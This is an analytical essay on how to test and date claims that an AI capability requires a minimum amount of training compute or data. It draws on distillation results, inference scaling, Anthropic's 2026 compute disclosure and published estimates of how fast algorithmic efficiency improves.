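The value of repeated text depends heavily on the training settings. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) asked how good a model they could get from 200 million tokens with unlimited compute. With a standard recipe, larger models eventually got worse, and the best loss was 3.75. This apparent limit of the data depended on the recipe's customary weight decay, a setting that pulls parameters towards zero and discourages memorization. The best value for their largest models was about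 30 times higher, and with it loss kept falling as models grew, towards an estimated limit of 3.43.

Training several models separately and averaging their predictions lowered the estimated limit to 3.17. By this estimate, the standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much data to match this. Some of that gain comes from extrapolating to infinitely many, infinitely large models, but averaging five actual models matched what the standard recipe would do with 3.75 times as much data.

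Kim and colleagues also continued training an existing 3-billion-parameter model on mathematical text. Eight copies trained repeatedly on 4 billion tokens scored 40.6% on average when combined, compared with 39.2% for one model trained on the full 73 billion. This comparison somewhat overstates how well combining copies makes up for less data, because the model trained on 73 billion tokens kept its original settings. Better settings alone had raised the score on 4 billion tokens from 30.6% to 34.5%.

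Kim and colleagues expect the savings in data to persist at larger scales, but the models they trained from scratch used at most 1.6 billion tokens, while DeepSeek-V3 was trained on 14.8 trillion. Nobody has published a comparable test near the scale of frontier models.

These savings in data can take much more compute. With 100 million unique tokens, Muennighoff and colleagues got their best loss by using about 7,000 times as much compute as the usual single pass with a small model. A developer with plenty of chips may therefore need far less text than one with few, so anyone who claims that a capability requires a trillion unique tokens has to state how much compute the developer can use.

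## Searching for cheaper ways to the same capability

The most direct way to test a claim that a capability requires a given amount of compute or data is to search for a way to achieve it with less, because one success refutes the claim, regardless of any prediction based on scaling curves. An ablation removes something from a working recipe, whereas this search can change everything except the capability itself.

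The success has to meet the claim's own conditions, such as its inference budget and its limits on the use of existing models.

### Better training recipes

Meta used about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024. Five months later, DeepSeek-V3 matched it with about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. In DeepSeek's own comparison, the two models scored about the same on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge (88.5% for DeepSeek-V3 and 88.6% for Llama), and DeepSeek-V3 scored much higher on a set of competition mathematics problems (90.2% to 73.8%). An estimate that a model of this quality required at least 10^25 FLOP would have seemed natural when Llama was released, but it would have been too high.

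The claim probably fails however the compute is counted. Even if the R1 model used to train some of DeepSeek-V3's reasoning took as much compute as DeepSeek-V3 itself, the total would be 6.6 × 10^24 FLOP. A success at 9 × 10^24 FLOP would have been much easier to dispute on these grounds.

Searches with a fixed target are rare, but the programmer Keller Jordan has run one in public since 2024. Contestants compete to find the fastest way to train a language model about the size of the smallest GPT-2 to a loss of 3.28 on a fixed set of web text, using eight H100 chips. The starting recipe took 45 minutes and 10 billion tokens. By early 2025 the record was under three minutes, with fewer than a billion tokens. Some of the speedup came from software that kept the chips busier, but training on fewer tokens also reduced the number of operations. The early records were beaten within weeks, so they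 did not show the minimum compute or data required.

The contest's runs use less than a millionth of 10^26 FLOP, and many of the tricks may not work at that scale. The contest is therefore better evidence of how much searching can improve a recipe than of how large models behave. The starting recipe was already respectable, and a group of mostly unpaid enthusiasts still found a fifteenfold speedup in under a year.

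### Distillation from a stronger model

In the simplest form of distillation, a strong model (the teacher) writes answers to many questions, and a weaker one (the student) trains to predict those answers token by token. The student gets worked solutions it would rarely have found by trial and error.

In January 2025, DeepSeek reported fine-tuning several smaller open models on about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning problems that its R1 model had solved. Separately, it trained one of those smaller models, Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter Qwen, with a long run of reinforcement learning and no teacher model. The scores below are from AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from a competition for strong high-school students.

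| Model | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 79.8% |
| Qwen 32B, distilled from R1 | 72.6% |
| Qwen 32B, reinforcement learning only | 47.0% |

The distillation took little compute. If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens and the student was trained on them twice, the $6ND$ formula gives about 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP. But the Qwen model had already been pretrained on about 18 trillion tokens, which took about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, slightly more than DeepSeek-V3, the model from which DeepSeek built R1. Including pretraining, the student took more compute than its teacher and scored lower. Distillation saved compute only for people who could start with both models already trained.

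DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning alone, and it scored 47%. DeepSeek concluded that small models trained this way would need enormous compute and might still not match distilled ones. Less than two months later, Alibaba released QwQ-32B, a model of the same size that relied on reinforcement learning and scored 79.5%. Alibaba did not say where the examples used to train its starting checkpoint came from, so a teacher model may have helped a little. Even so, DeepSeek's result was clearly a poor guide to what a model of that size could do.

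In a 2025 project called s1, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues collected 59,000 questions and picked 1,000 that were hard, varied and well formatted, with solutions by Google's Gemini. Fine-tuning a Qwen 32B model on these took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, which is about 10^19 FLOP, or $14 of chip time at $2 per chip-hour. The model's AIME score rose from 26.7% to 50.0%. It reached 56.7% when the researchers made the model reason for longer by adding the word "Wait" whenever it was about to stop. OpenAI's o1-preview had scored 44.6%.

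The choice of examples mattered, since training on a random 1,000 gave only 36.7%. Training on all 59,000 gave 53.3%, which is just one more problem solved than with the selected 1,000. The Qwen model had probably learned most of the mathematics in pretraining and needed to learn only how to reason at length. So s1 refutes the claim that a good model needs a large reasoning dataset or a large reinforcement-learning run to acquire this skill. It provides almost no evidence about how much compute the skill requires from scratch.

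In 2025, Dan Busbridge and colleagues at Apple measured when distillation saves compute overall. They found that if a teacher already exists, or will serve many students, distillation beats ordinary pretraining up to an amount of compute that grows with the student's size. Ordinary pretraining uses compute better when a developer has to train a teacher for only one student. They measured pretraining loss, so the result may not hold for skills that come mainly from reinforcement learning. Still, it suggests that distillation will refute many claims about what a developer needs when it can use existing models, but few claims about what it needs when starting from scratch.

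Distilled models can also be mistaken for counterexamples. In 2023 Arnav Gudibande and colleagues fine-tuned open models on ChatGPT's answers, and human raters found the results competitive with ChatGPT. More careful tests showed that the models had learned ChatGPT's style but closed little of the gap in factual knowledge, except on the kinds of task the training examples covered. Anyone who presents a distilled model as a counterexample should therefore test it on tasks unlike those in its training examples.

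### More inference compute in place of training

In 2021, Andy Jones measured how much inference compute could be replaced by training compute in Hex, a board game in which two players each try to connect opposite sides of the board. His programs combined a neural network with a search that looked ahead from the current position, and a better-trained network needed less search to play equally well. Each tenfold increase in training compute cut the inference compute needed for the same playing strength to about a fifteenth, down to the point where the program did almost no searching.

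The training compute needed to reach a given level of play in Hex depends on the inference budget. Each inference budget $I$ has a different minimum, $C^*(k, I)$, and these minimums form a curve. Along Jones's curve, inference compute is proportional to training compute raised to the power −1.2, so 10 times as much training compute reduces the inference compute needed by a factor of $10^{1.2} \approx 16$.

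Suppose the same exchange rate held for the running example, and that the least training compute for a model to reach an ECI of 174 on 10^16 FLOP per question were 4 × 10^26. That inference budget is about 20,000 tokens for a model with 250 billion active parameters. The rest of the curve follows:

| Training compute | Inference per question | Total for a million questions | Total for ten billion questions |
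|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10^26 | 1.0 × 10^16 | 4.0 × 10^26 | 5.0 × 10^26 |
| 2 × 10^26 | 2.3 × 10^16 | 2.0 × 10^26 | 4.3 × 10^26 |
| 1 × 10^26 | 5.3 × 10^16 | 1.0 × 10^26 | 6.3 × 10^26 |
| 4 × 10^25 | 1.6 × 10^17 | 4.0 × 10^25 | 1.6 × 10^27 |

On this invented curve, the claim in the running example is true if it allows 2 × 10^16 FLOP per question and false if it allows 2 × 10^17. The last two columns show that the best amount of training compute depends on how many questions the model will answer. A company that expects ten billion questions would do best with about 2 × 10^26 FLOP of training, because the extra training saves inference compute on every question. A group with a million questions would train the smallest model that works. Popular products are therefore poor evidence of how little training compute a small user would need.

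Experiments with language models support the general shape of the curve, but not a single exchange rate. Bradley Brown and colleagues found in 2024 that an open DeepSeek model fixed 15.9% of the software bugs in a benchmark with one attempt per bug, and 56% with 250. The best systems of the time fixed 43% with one attempt. The benchmark had tests that could identify a working fix. On mathematics problems without such a check, the methods for picking the right answer stopped improving after a few hundred attempts, even though the correct answer was increasingly likely to be among the attempts.

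Charlie Snell and colleagues, also in 2024, compared a small model given extra inference compute with a model about 14 times larger. The small model did better on problems it could already solve some of the time. On the hardest problems, putting the compute into pretraining worked better. More attempts don't help a model that never produces a right answer, so at some point the real curve turns upward much more sharply than Jones's.

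Returns to inference compute also shrink as more is used. In December 2024, an early version of o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1, a test of colored-grid puzzles, and 87.5% with 172 times as much compute.

A benchmark score reported without its inference budget can't be placed on a curve of performance against compute. In *AI #172*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the researcher Noam Brown, who asks companies to plot scores against tokens, cost or time, or at least to report the budget behind each score. Mowshowitz thinks safety tests should keep adding compute until adding more barely helps, though he doubts that scores keep rising linearly.

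### Small systems for one task

Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, a researcher at Samsung, published the Tiny Recursive Model in October 2025. It has 7 million parameters, roughly a hundred-thousandth as many as DeepSeek's R1. Its two-layer network repeatedly updates a draft answer and some working notes until the answer settles. It scored 44.6% on ARC-AGI-1, above R1 (15.8%) and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (37.0%) but below Grok 4 (66.7%).

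Training took about three days on four H100s, which could perform at most 10^21 FLOP in that time. Training R1's base model alone took over 3,000 times as much compute. Someone who had inferred from the language models' scores that 40% on this test requires 10^24 FLOP would have overestimated the requirement by a factor of at least a thousand.

The Tiny Recursive Model can only solve grid puzzles. Before attempting a puzzle, it has to train on the worked examples that come with it, and Jolicoeur-Martineau expanded those examples about a thousandfold by rotating the grids and swapping their colors. The model is a good counterexample to a claim about the compute or data needed for a given score on ARC-AGI-1. But if the score was meant to represent reasoning in general, the model's result mostly shows that the claim defined the capability poorly.

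The running example is harder to challenge with specialized systems because the ECI combines 41 benchmarks. In principle, a developer could build a specialist for each benchmark and a program that sends each question to the right one. Nobody has come close to a score of 174 this way, and many of the benchmarks need broad knowledge that a tiny network can't store. A claim about a dangerous capability may cover only one narrow task, so anyone defending it also has to rule out specialized systems.

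### Anthropic's disclosure of December 4, 2026

The most important recent evidence is Anthropic's disclosure that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Sam McCandlish disclosed this on X, where he wrote that people overestimate the compute behind the company's models. Radar Digital reported that Kaplan posted the same statement that day. The Chinese news agency Cailian (财联社) reported it as the company's position in *Anthropic：已就前沿模型发展节奏问题与OpenAI进行了交流* (2026).

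McCandlish said that compute tracks the advance of the frontier less closely than people expect, and that much of the recent gain came from better algorithms, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Better algorithms let a model become more capable with the same compute or less, as 自由時報's *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026) explains. He expects progress to speed up as AI takes over more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs barely grow. He also said that developers usually keep their compute figures secret from competitors, but that Anthropic now considered the issue important enough to publish its own despite the drawbacks. The company wants lawmakers to lower the compute threshold for large developers to 10^25 FLOP, so the disclosure also supports its policy position.

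Many outsiders had assumed far more compute. Two days earlier, EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* had put leading frontier models at roughly 10^27 FLOP. In 2025, Anthropic told the business professor Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars, but that later models would be much bigger, according to a note that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced. Those later models could still have stayed under 10^26 FLOP. At $2 per H100-hour and 40% efficiency, $30 million buys about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so a model could use four times as much compute and remain below that level.

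The disclosure shows that advancing the frontier in 2026 did not require a run of at least 10^26 FLOP. It does not refute the running example, because Anthropic gave no figures for individual models and the strongest ones may be exceptions. At the recent pace of about 14 ECI points a year, a model that led the field in February could be about ten points below 174. In the comments on backslashN's post, Vladimir Nesov guesses that the models below 10^26 include several versions of Opus 4 and perhaps Opus 5.0, but not Fable, Mythos or Opus 5.5.

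The figure includes reinforcement learning, but the news reports do not mention how Anthropic counts synthetic data or teacher models. That could matter a lot because, according to 机器之心, Kaplan said that huge amounts of compute still go into experiments and synthetic data. Nesov speculates that Opus 4.8 may have learned partly from the larger Mythos 5. If so, a count that leaves out Mythos 5 would be accurate for Opus 4.8's own training run but would greatly underestimate the compute needed to build Opus 4.8 from scratch.

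A small training run also doesn't mean a small company could have done the same. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure from July to September 2026, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. At the same prices as before, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $140 million, or 1.4% of that. Much of the rest presumably went on serving customers, but some paid for the experiments that found the efficient methods. McCandlish believes Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, though he can't see their figures. If he is right, other companies may need more than 10^26 FLOP until they discover or copy Anthropic's methods.

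LessWrong commenters drew mostly pessimistic conclusions. backslashN pointed to Plan A, a proposal for an international pause that would make advances in training methods public. Its designers thought this safe because inspectors would monitor every cluster large enough to use those methods. If frontier models need less compute than the designers assumed, more clusters are dangerous and some may escape inspection. The user 2001zhaozhao added that efficient methods seem easier to find than the designers thought, so a pause could not last as long.

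Nesov was less alarmed because the dangerous capabilities may appear only in models larger than those Anthropic was describing. He guesses that a pretraining run Anthropic has postponed to January 2027 will take about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP. Even if he is right, that would be the compute used, which may be more than the compute required, and the model would be stronger than the running example needs.

### When a search finds nothing

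A failed search supports a requirement claim to the extent that it would have succeeded if a cheaper method existed. Let $p$ be the probability, before the search, that such a method exists, and $q$ the probability that the search would find it if it does. After a failure, the probability that it exists is

$$\frac{p\,(1-q)}{p\,(1-q) + (1-p)}$$

If $p$ is 50%, a failed search that had a 20% chance of finding the method, if it exists, lowers the probability that it exists only to 44%, while a failed search that had a 90% chance lowers it to 9%.

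An estimate of $q$ starts with the searchers. They need the skill to carry out the best known methods and enough chips to try them at the relevant scale, which rules out nearly every university for the running example. They also need access to methods that companies keep secret, or the search covers only public ones. A sponsor can test the searchers by setting a target that it already knows how to reach with less compute or data, then checking whether they find the method.

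How hard a team searches matters as much as how skilled it is. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning on the 32-billion-parameter model looked like a serious attempt, but Alibaba did far better with a model of the same size. A good record of a search therefore shows which recipes the team tried, how well it tuned each one, how the best result changed over time, and whether the team also tried distillation, longer inference and specialized systems where the claim permits them. If results were still improving every month when the money ran out, the search ended too early. A long plateau, with different approaches stuck at about the same amount of compute, is much more persuasive evidence that the capability requires that much.

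A failure to find a method that needs less compute would be more informative if it came from developers who are short of chips, as Chinese developers have been under American export controls. They have a strong reason to look for one, while the richest companies have little.

Ten failed searches for a method that needs less compute or data can provide ten times as much evidence against its existence as one failure, or hardly more, depending on how independent the searches are. If such a method exists and ten teams each have an independent 20% chance of finding it, the chance that all of them miss it is $0.8^{10}$, or about 11%, and their joint failure lowers the probability that it exists from 50% to about 10%. If all ten work from the same paper and share its mistakes, the probability falls only to near 44%, as it would after a single failure.

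Between 2020 and early 2022, OpenAI, AI21 Labs, DeepMind, and Microsoft with Nvidia trained models of 175 to 530 billion parameters, each on about 300 billion tokens. The field had largely accepted the 2020 scaling advice, so the four groups' similar choices were not fully independent evidence that models of that quality had to be that large. Hoffmann's team then trained Chinchilla with the same compute as DeepMind's Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data, and Chinchilla was clearly better.

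Even long and independent searches can miss a more efficient method. In 1969 Volker Strassen published a method for multiplying matrices that, applied twice, multiplies two 4 × 4 matrices using 49 scalar multiplications. Mathematicians looked for improvements for decades. In 2025 AlphaEvolve, an AI system from Google DeepMind, found a method that uses 48 for matrices of complex numbers. If AI systems become much better at this kind of research, as McCandlish expects, a failure by human researchers in 2024 will be weak evidence of what a search in 2027 would find.

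The absence of a published counterexample is weak evidence that none exists, because the people most likely to have one have commercial reasons to keep it secret. Until December 4, an outsider looking for a frontier model trained with less than 10^26 FLOP in 2026 might well have found no confirmed case, although Anthropic had already released several.

One attempt at the running example's 9 × 10^25 FLOP costs about $125 million in chip time, so a search with twenty attempts would cost $2.5 billion and could at best reproduce a model that already exists. Each attempt would cost a small fraction as much at a lower capability level, such as an ECI of 150. If several independent teams could not get far below the compute of the best known model at that level, that would be some reason to expect the same at an ECI of 174, but only if the available savings don't grow with scale.

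## Measuring how fast the requirement falls

Whenever somebody reaches a known capability with less compute than the previous record, the two dates give a rate. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, nearly matched GPT-5's ECI about eight months later with roughly a seventh of the compute. If the least compute used drops from $C_1$ to $C_2$ in $n$ months, the yearly factor is

$$r = \left(\frac{C_1}{C_2}\right)^{12/n}$$

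For this pair, $r$ is about 18. Published estimates range from about 3 to about 60, mainly because researchers hold different things fixed and count different resources.

| Method | What stays fixed | What falls | Factor per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression with a time term | Loss on a set of texts | Pretraining compute | 2.8 |
| Least compute used for each score | Score on a benchmark index | Mostly pretraining compute | 16 to 60 |
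| Benchmark index with a slope for compute | Capability on a fitted scale | Training compute | About 10, from a cross-check |
| Inference prices | Score on one benchmark | Cost of running a model | 3, after adjustments |

### A regression with a time term

The best-known estimate is now mostly history. It comes from the 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues behind the 22,000-fold gain, which fitted published losses with a scaling law in which parameters and tokens become more useful every year:

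$$L = E + \frac{A}{(N e^{g_N t})^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{(D e^{g_D t})^{\beta}}$$

Here $t$ is the time in years, and $g_N$ and $g_D$ are the rates at which better methods make each parameter and each token more effective. A year later, a developer can reach the same loss with a model smaller by a factor of $e^{g_N}$ and a dataset smaller by a factor of $e^{g_D}$. Since compute is $6ND$, it falls by a factor of $e^{g_N+g_D}$. In the fit, the compute required halved about every eight months, or fell by a factor of 2.8 a year. The 95% interval for the halving time was 5 to 14 months, which corresponds to a factor of 5.3 to 1.8 a year.

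This is probably too low for a capability such as an ECI of 174, because pretraining loss leaves out all progress in reinforcement learning.

The regression also assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given date. If the developers with the most compute also have the best methods, the regression attributes part of the methods' effect to compute and understates progress. If smaller developers have the better methods, it overstates progress. Epoch AI reports Parker Whitfill's argument that, for this reason, the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower than a model of this kind suggests. Dividing the exponent by nine would turn a factor of 2.8 a year into 1.12.

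### The least compute used for each score

Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute took a simpler approach. Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, picked a score on the Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Going through the models of 2023 to 2025 in order of release, Scher kept each one that reached the score with less compute than any before it, then drew the best-fitting line through them. The slope of that line, on a logarithmic scale, is the yearly fall. Repeating this at 13 scores gave very uneven results, including these:

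| Score reached | Models on the line | Factor per year |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8 | 8.6 |
| 25 | 7 | 210 |
| 30 | 5 | 17 |
| 45 | 6 | 30,000 |
| 50 | 2 | 2.1 |

The median slope is 16, and an average that gives more weight to scores that had more models is 57. The headline range of 16 to 60 therefore comes from summarizing the same lines in two ways, and the uncertainty is much wider. Scher's estimate for the following year was a factor of 20, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

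The line at 45 covers less than seven months and starts with xAI's Grok 3, which used a great deal of compute. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same level with far less, though training did not become ten times as efficient in that week. One critic suspected that the whole result came from Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, which also used a lot of compute for its quality. When Scher removed both, the average fell from 57 to 44 and the median stayed at 16, so the two models raised the average but don't explain the whole result.

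Errors in the compute figures are a more general problem, because this method selects the lowest figures. Suppose 20 equally capable models come out in a year, all trained with 10^24 FLOP, and outsiders' estimates are typically off by a factor of two in either direction. The lowest of the 20 estimates will on average be about 3.6 times too low. A line through the successive record lows would slope downwards even though nothing had improved. Early versions of Scher's analysis gave a factor of about 200 because of wrong figures for a couple of small models.

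Some other errors also push the estimate up. Developers may tune newer models more to the benchmarks, and test questions leak into training data over time. Missing models can push the estimate either way. If an efficient early model is left out because it has no public compute estimate, the line starts too high and looks too steep, but if an efficient late model is missing, the line looks too flat.

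Scher also used the rate to make a testable forecast. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scored 65.9 on the index in September 2025 with an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Scher predicted that by September 2026 somebody would have reached 65 with about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, with an 80% interval from 1.9 × 10^22 to 1.9 × 10^24. Checking the forecast requires the 2025 version of the index.

### A benchmark index with a slope for compute

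In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues tried to separate the effect of methods from the effect of compute. They wrote a model's capability as

$$C_m = k\log_{10} F_m + b_m$$

where $F_m$ is its training compute, $k$ is the gain from ten times as much compute, and $b_m$ is the quality of its methods and data. They estimated $k$ from 12 models in three generations of Meta's Llama, since models within a generation differ mainly in compute. With $k$ known, they could calculate $b_m$ for every other model and see how fast it rose. If it rises by $\Delta b$ a year, the compute for a fixed capability falls by a factor of $10^{\Delta b/k}$.

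Because $k$ is in the exponent, the estimated rate of fall is very sensitive to it. Suppose methods add 10 ECI points a year. If ten times as much compute also adds 10 points, the requirement falls by a factor of 10 each year. If it adds only 5 points, the factor is 100, and if it adds 20, the factor is 3.2. Twelve models from one company, Meta, are weak evidence for the value of $k$. If other developers gain more ECI points from extra compute than Meta did, the method overstates the fall.

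Ho and colleagues tried to leave out distilled models, so their main estimate fits a claim about training from scratch better than Scher's does. Some distilled models probably remained, though, because developers often don't disclose distillation. As a check, Ho's team also drew lines like Scher's. These lines gave yearly factors from 2 to 400, with a median of about 10. Ho's team considered them less reliable than the main method, while Scher considered them more reliable because they used more models.

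Epoch AI's essay on software progress estimates that the training compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of about 10 a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. This counts all training compute, including the later stages. The essay also compares two OpenAI models, which avoids the need for an industry-wide estimate. gpt-oss-20b took about as much training compute as GPT-3 but scored much higher on MMLU. Converting that difference into compute, using the scores of OpenAI's other non-reasoning models, gives a factor of 2 to 5 a year. The comparison covers only one company and one benchmark, but it rules out a few wasteful early runs at other companies as the explanation for the whole fall.

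### Prices for running a model

Prices are much easier to find than training compute. In *The Price of Progress* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score had fallen by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. They also looked only at open models, where competition keeps profit margins low, and divided out the falling price of hardware. The remaining decline was a factor of about 3 a year, as quoted in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*.

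This is close to the 2.8 from the 2024 regression, but the two numbers measure different things. Developers can lower the price of an answer by training a smaller model on far more text, which increases the training compute.

Training compute can also fall while the cost of running the model rises. Scher compared two Alibaba models released about seven and a half months apart. Qwen2.5-72B took about 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Qwen3-30B-A3B took 7.8 × 10^23, an eleventh as much, and did better on the tests. But the newer model reasons at length, and it produced about 60 million tokens on the tests, compared with 8.5 million for the older one. Running the tests cost roughly $38 for the newer model and $3.40 for the older one, an elevenfold increase. Under a requirement claim with a tight inference budget, the newer model would not count as a success.

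Prices per token are an even worse measure because they don't reflect how many tokens a model uses. Scher found that these prices fell by a median factor of 37 per year.

### First arrival and catching up

All these records show compute that somebody used. Write $U_t$ for the least compute anyone has used to reach a capability by date $t$, $C^*_t$ for the least that would have been enough with the methods known then, and $s_t$ for the ratio between them:

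$$U_t = s_t\,C^*_t, \qquad s_t \ge 1$$

The first developer to reach a capability rarely tries to economize, so $s_t$ may start at 5 or 10. Later developers try to reach the same level with less, and $s_t$ shrinks towards 1. If $s_t$ falls from 5 to 1 in a year while better methods halve $C^*_t$, the record falls tenfold even though the requirement only halves, because eliminating the slack in the first run accounts for the other factor of five.

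Developers who catch up also know that the capability is possible, may have read how the first developer did it, and can train on the first model's outputs. Scher argues that an estimate of catching up should include all these advantages because future developers will have them too. That is right for a claim about what a group can do given existing models. But including all of them is wrong for the from-scratch version of the running example, so a factor of 16 to 60 probably overstates how fast that requirement falls.

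Forecasters of frontier AI instead want to know how much better the leading developers' next models would be if their compute stayed the same. Nobody can work this out from a list of releases, because it depends on how last year's methods would have performed with this year's compute. A developer can estimate it by extending last year's scaling curve. Davidson (2026) guesses in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that rumors of tenfold yearly gains inside companies come from such calculations.

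### Byrnes's objections to the usual rates

Steven Byrnes argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that most of these figures are misleading. He estimates that improvements to the core learning method since 2018, apart from the transformer and its correct settings, add up to less than a factor of 10, or about 30% a year.

He attributes much of the eight-month halving to the transformer's growing advantage at larger scales, which appears in the regression as new progress even in years when developers only made their runs bigger. This is a serious problem for anyone who uses the 2.8 figure to date a requirement, because an advantage that appears only in larger runs doesn't lower the compute needed for a capability that developers have already reached with smaller ones.

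Byrnes also disputes a figure from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who guessed in 2025 that better methods were worth about a factor of 4 a year. Over seven years that would compound to a factor of about 16,000. Byrnes suspects the figure involves double counting. Suppose a company's chips run at 60% utilisation, a larger cluster brings this down to 40%, and engineers get it back to 60%. The company may record a 1.5-fold gain from better software, but an outsider who multiplies the number of chips by 60% has already counted that gain as extra compute.

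As a check, Byrnes looked at nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training it costs $73, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019, so the cost halved about every nine months. He guesses that cheaper hardware contributed a factor of 6, better learning methods 5, software that uses the chips better 2.5, and better data 8. Only the learning methods and the data reduce the number of operations. Together they reduce it by a factor of 40 in seven years, or 1.7 a year, compared with a factor of 2.5 a year for the cost.

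Patel and Han's controlled experiment supports the same conclusion. They found a 3.7-fold gain from changes in model recipes between 2019 and 2025, or a factor of 1.24 a year, which is close to Byrnes's 30%. Better data added a further factor of 1.5 a year. They tested neither reinforcement learning nor synthetic data, so the total for a modern developer is surely higher.

Commenters suggested that Amodei might have meant only the current rate, with slower progress before. Byrnes replied that even then Amodei's words implied at least a factor of 3,000 in seven years. Other comments persuaded Byrnes to raise his own estimate for the core learning method from a factor of 3–5 to a factor of 10.

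The Epoch AI essay accepts much of the point about scale but still estimates a rate of 10 times a year. One reason is that capabilities kept improving in a year when training compute hardly grew. The transformer's advantage at larger scales cannot explain that improvement, but better data can. Gains from better data count because reaching an ECI of 174 with less compute refutes a compute requirement whether the savings came from data or architecture. Byrnes is persuasive about what caused the fall and about the regression, but his 30% covers only one of the causes, so it should not serve as the rate for a requirement claim.

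### The break in OpenAI's loss

OpenAI's loss figures suggest that the fall may have sped up recently. Cotra, Denain and a co-author at the evaluation organization METR fitted two straight lines to the losses, leaving out an unreleased model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since then, 7.1 times as fast. Other reasonable fits give 4 to 10 times, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Going from GPT-4's loss of 0.91 to 0.76 would take about seven years at the older rate and about one year at the newer rate.

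These results don't yet show how fast the compute requirement falls. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, wishes for the same plot with training FLOP on the horizontal axis, which would answer much of the question. Without that plot, the answer depends on the irreducible loss of OpenAI's test set, which nobody outside the company knows. The table below uses the exponents of the corrected Chinchilla fit, which may not suit program code, and assumes that actual compute grows fivefold in the year.

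| Assumed irreducible loss | Effective compute needed to go from 0.91 to 0.76 | Share due to better methods |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 5 times | None |
| 0.5 | 13 times | 2.6 times |
| 0.7 | 1,100 times | 220 times |

The same drop in loss could therefore mean that methods stood still or that they improved at a rate without precedent.

AI-assisted research is one possible explanation. AI systems can now run many experiments with little help, and Patel and Han cite Ryan Greenblatt's observation that automated researchers could have found many past improvements in training data just by testing them. The timing fits, but there is little other public evidence that AI-assisted research explains OpenAI's loss.

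gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a duller account. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Then, around March 2026, came a model with the internal name Spud, which the company's president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Some five or six months separate Spud from the pretraining behind GPT-6.2 Astra, long enough for another large run, since outsiders usually put the longest runs at three to four months. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied the research it had saved up, and caught up on size in a few steps. gw calls this the hypothesis to beat.

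If gw is right, the recent rate won't last, and an average over both periods is a better estimate of the future rate. METR's two slopes together give an average fall of about 0.05 a year from March 2023 to November 2026, a third of the recent rate.

The break could also be an artefact of measurement, as the philosopher Toby Ord suspects. Mowshowitz doubts it but grants that it is possible with such a small test set. The change of tokenizer could explain part of the contrast. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so measurements not corrected for the switch would understate the progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and make the early line look too flat. The switch could not have caused the steep fall in 2026, because it happened long before then.

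Anthropic's losses also seem to have fallen faster in 2026, on different text, which is evidence against the speed-up being purely an artefact. But the change is less clear than OpenAI's, and METR attributes part of the difference to Anthropic's loss having kept falling before 2026 while OpenAI's was nearly flat. That is roughly what we would expect if gw is right, since a company that never stalled has less to catch up on. AI assistance may also have helped both companies.

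Techkoll reports that neither of two capability scores, the ECI and METR's own index, shows a break matching the one in loss. METR researchers suggested on December 5 that models also differ in how well they use extra output tokens. OpenAI's earlier gains may have come mostly from using those tokens better, which raises scores without changing loss.

One company's delay in adopting a method can be mistaken for a general change. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, nostalgebraist points out that the slope of OpenAI's ECI trend roughly doubled in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Many people credit Anthropic's speedup to AI coding agents, but nostalgebraist asks why it shouldn't be the result of the same switch to large-scale reinforcement learning, made a year later.

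### When a requirement expires

If the compute for a fixed capability falls by a factor of $r$ every year, the time it takes to go from $C_1$ to $C_2$ is

$$T = \frac{\log(C_1/C_2)}{\log r}$$

| Fall in compute | 3 times a year | 10 times a year | 60 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^26 to 10^26 FLOP | 1 year | 6 months | 3 months |
| 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP | 2.1 years | 1 year | 7 months |
| 10^26 to 10^24 FLOP | 4.2 years | 2 years | 1.1 years |

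The first row applies to the running example if Vladimir Nesov's guess of 3 × 10^26 FLOP for Fable 5.0 is also about right for Fable 5.2. The claim that a model at 174 requires at least 10^26 FLOP would then become false between March and December 2027. For any given rate, these dates err on the late side, because the starting figure is the compute used, which may exceed the compute required. If 10^26 FLOP would already be enough with methods that somebody knows today, the claim is already false, though nobody has noticed.

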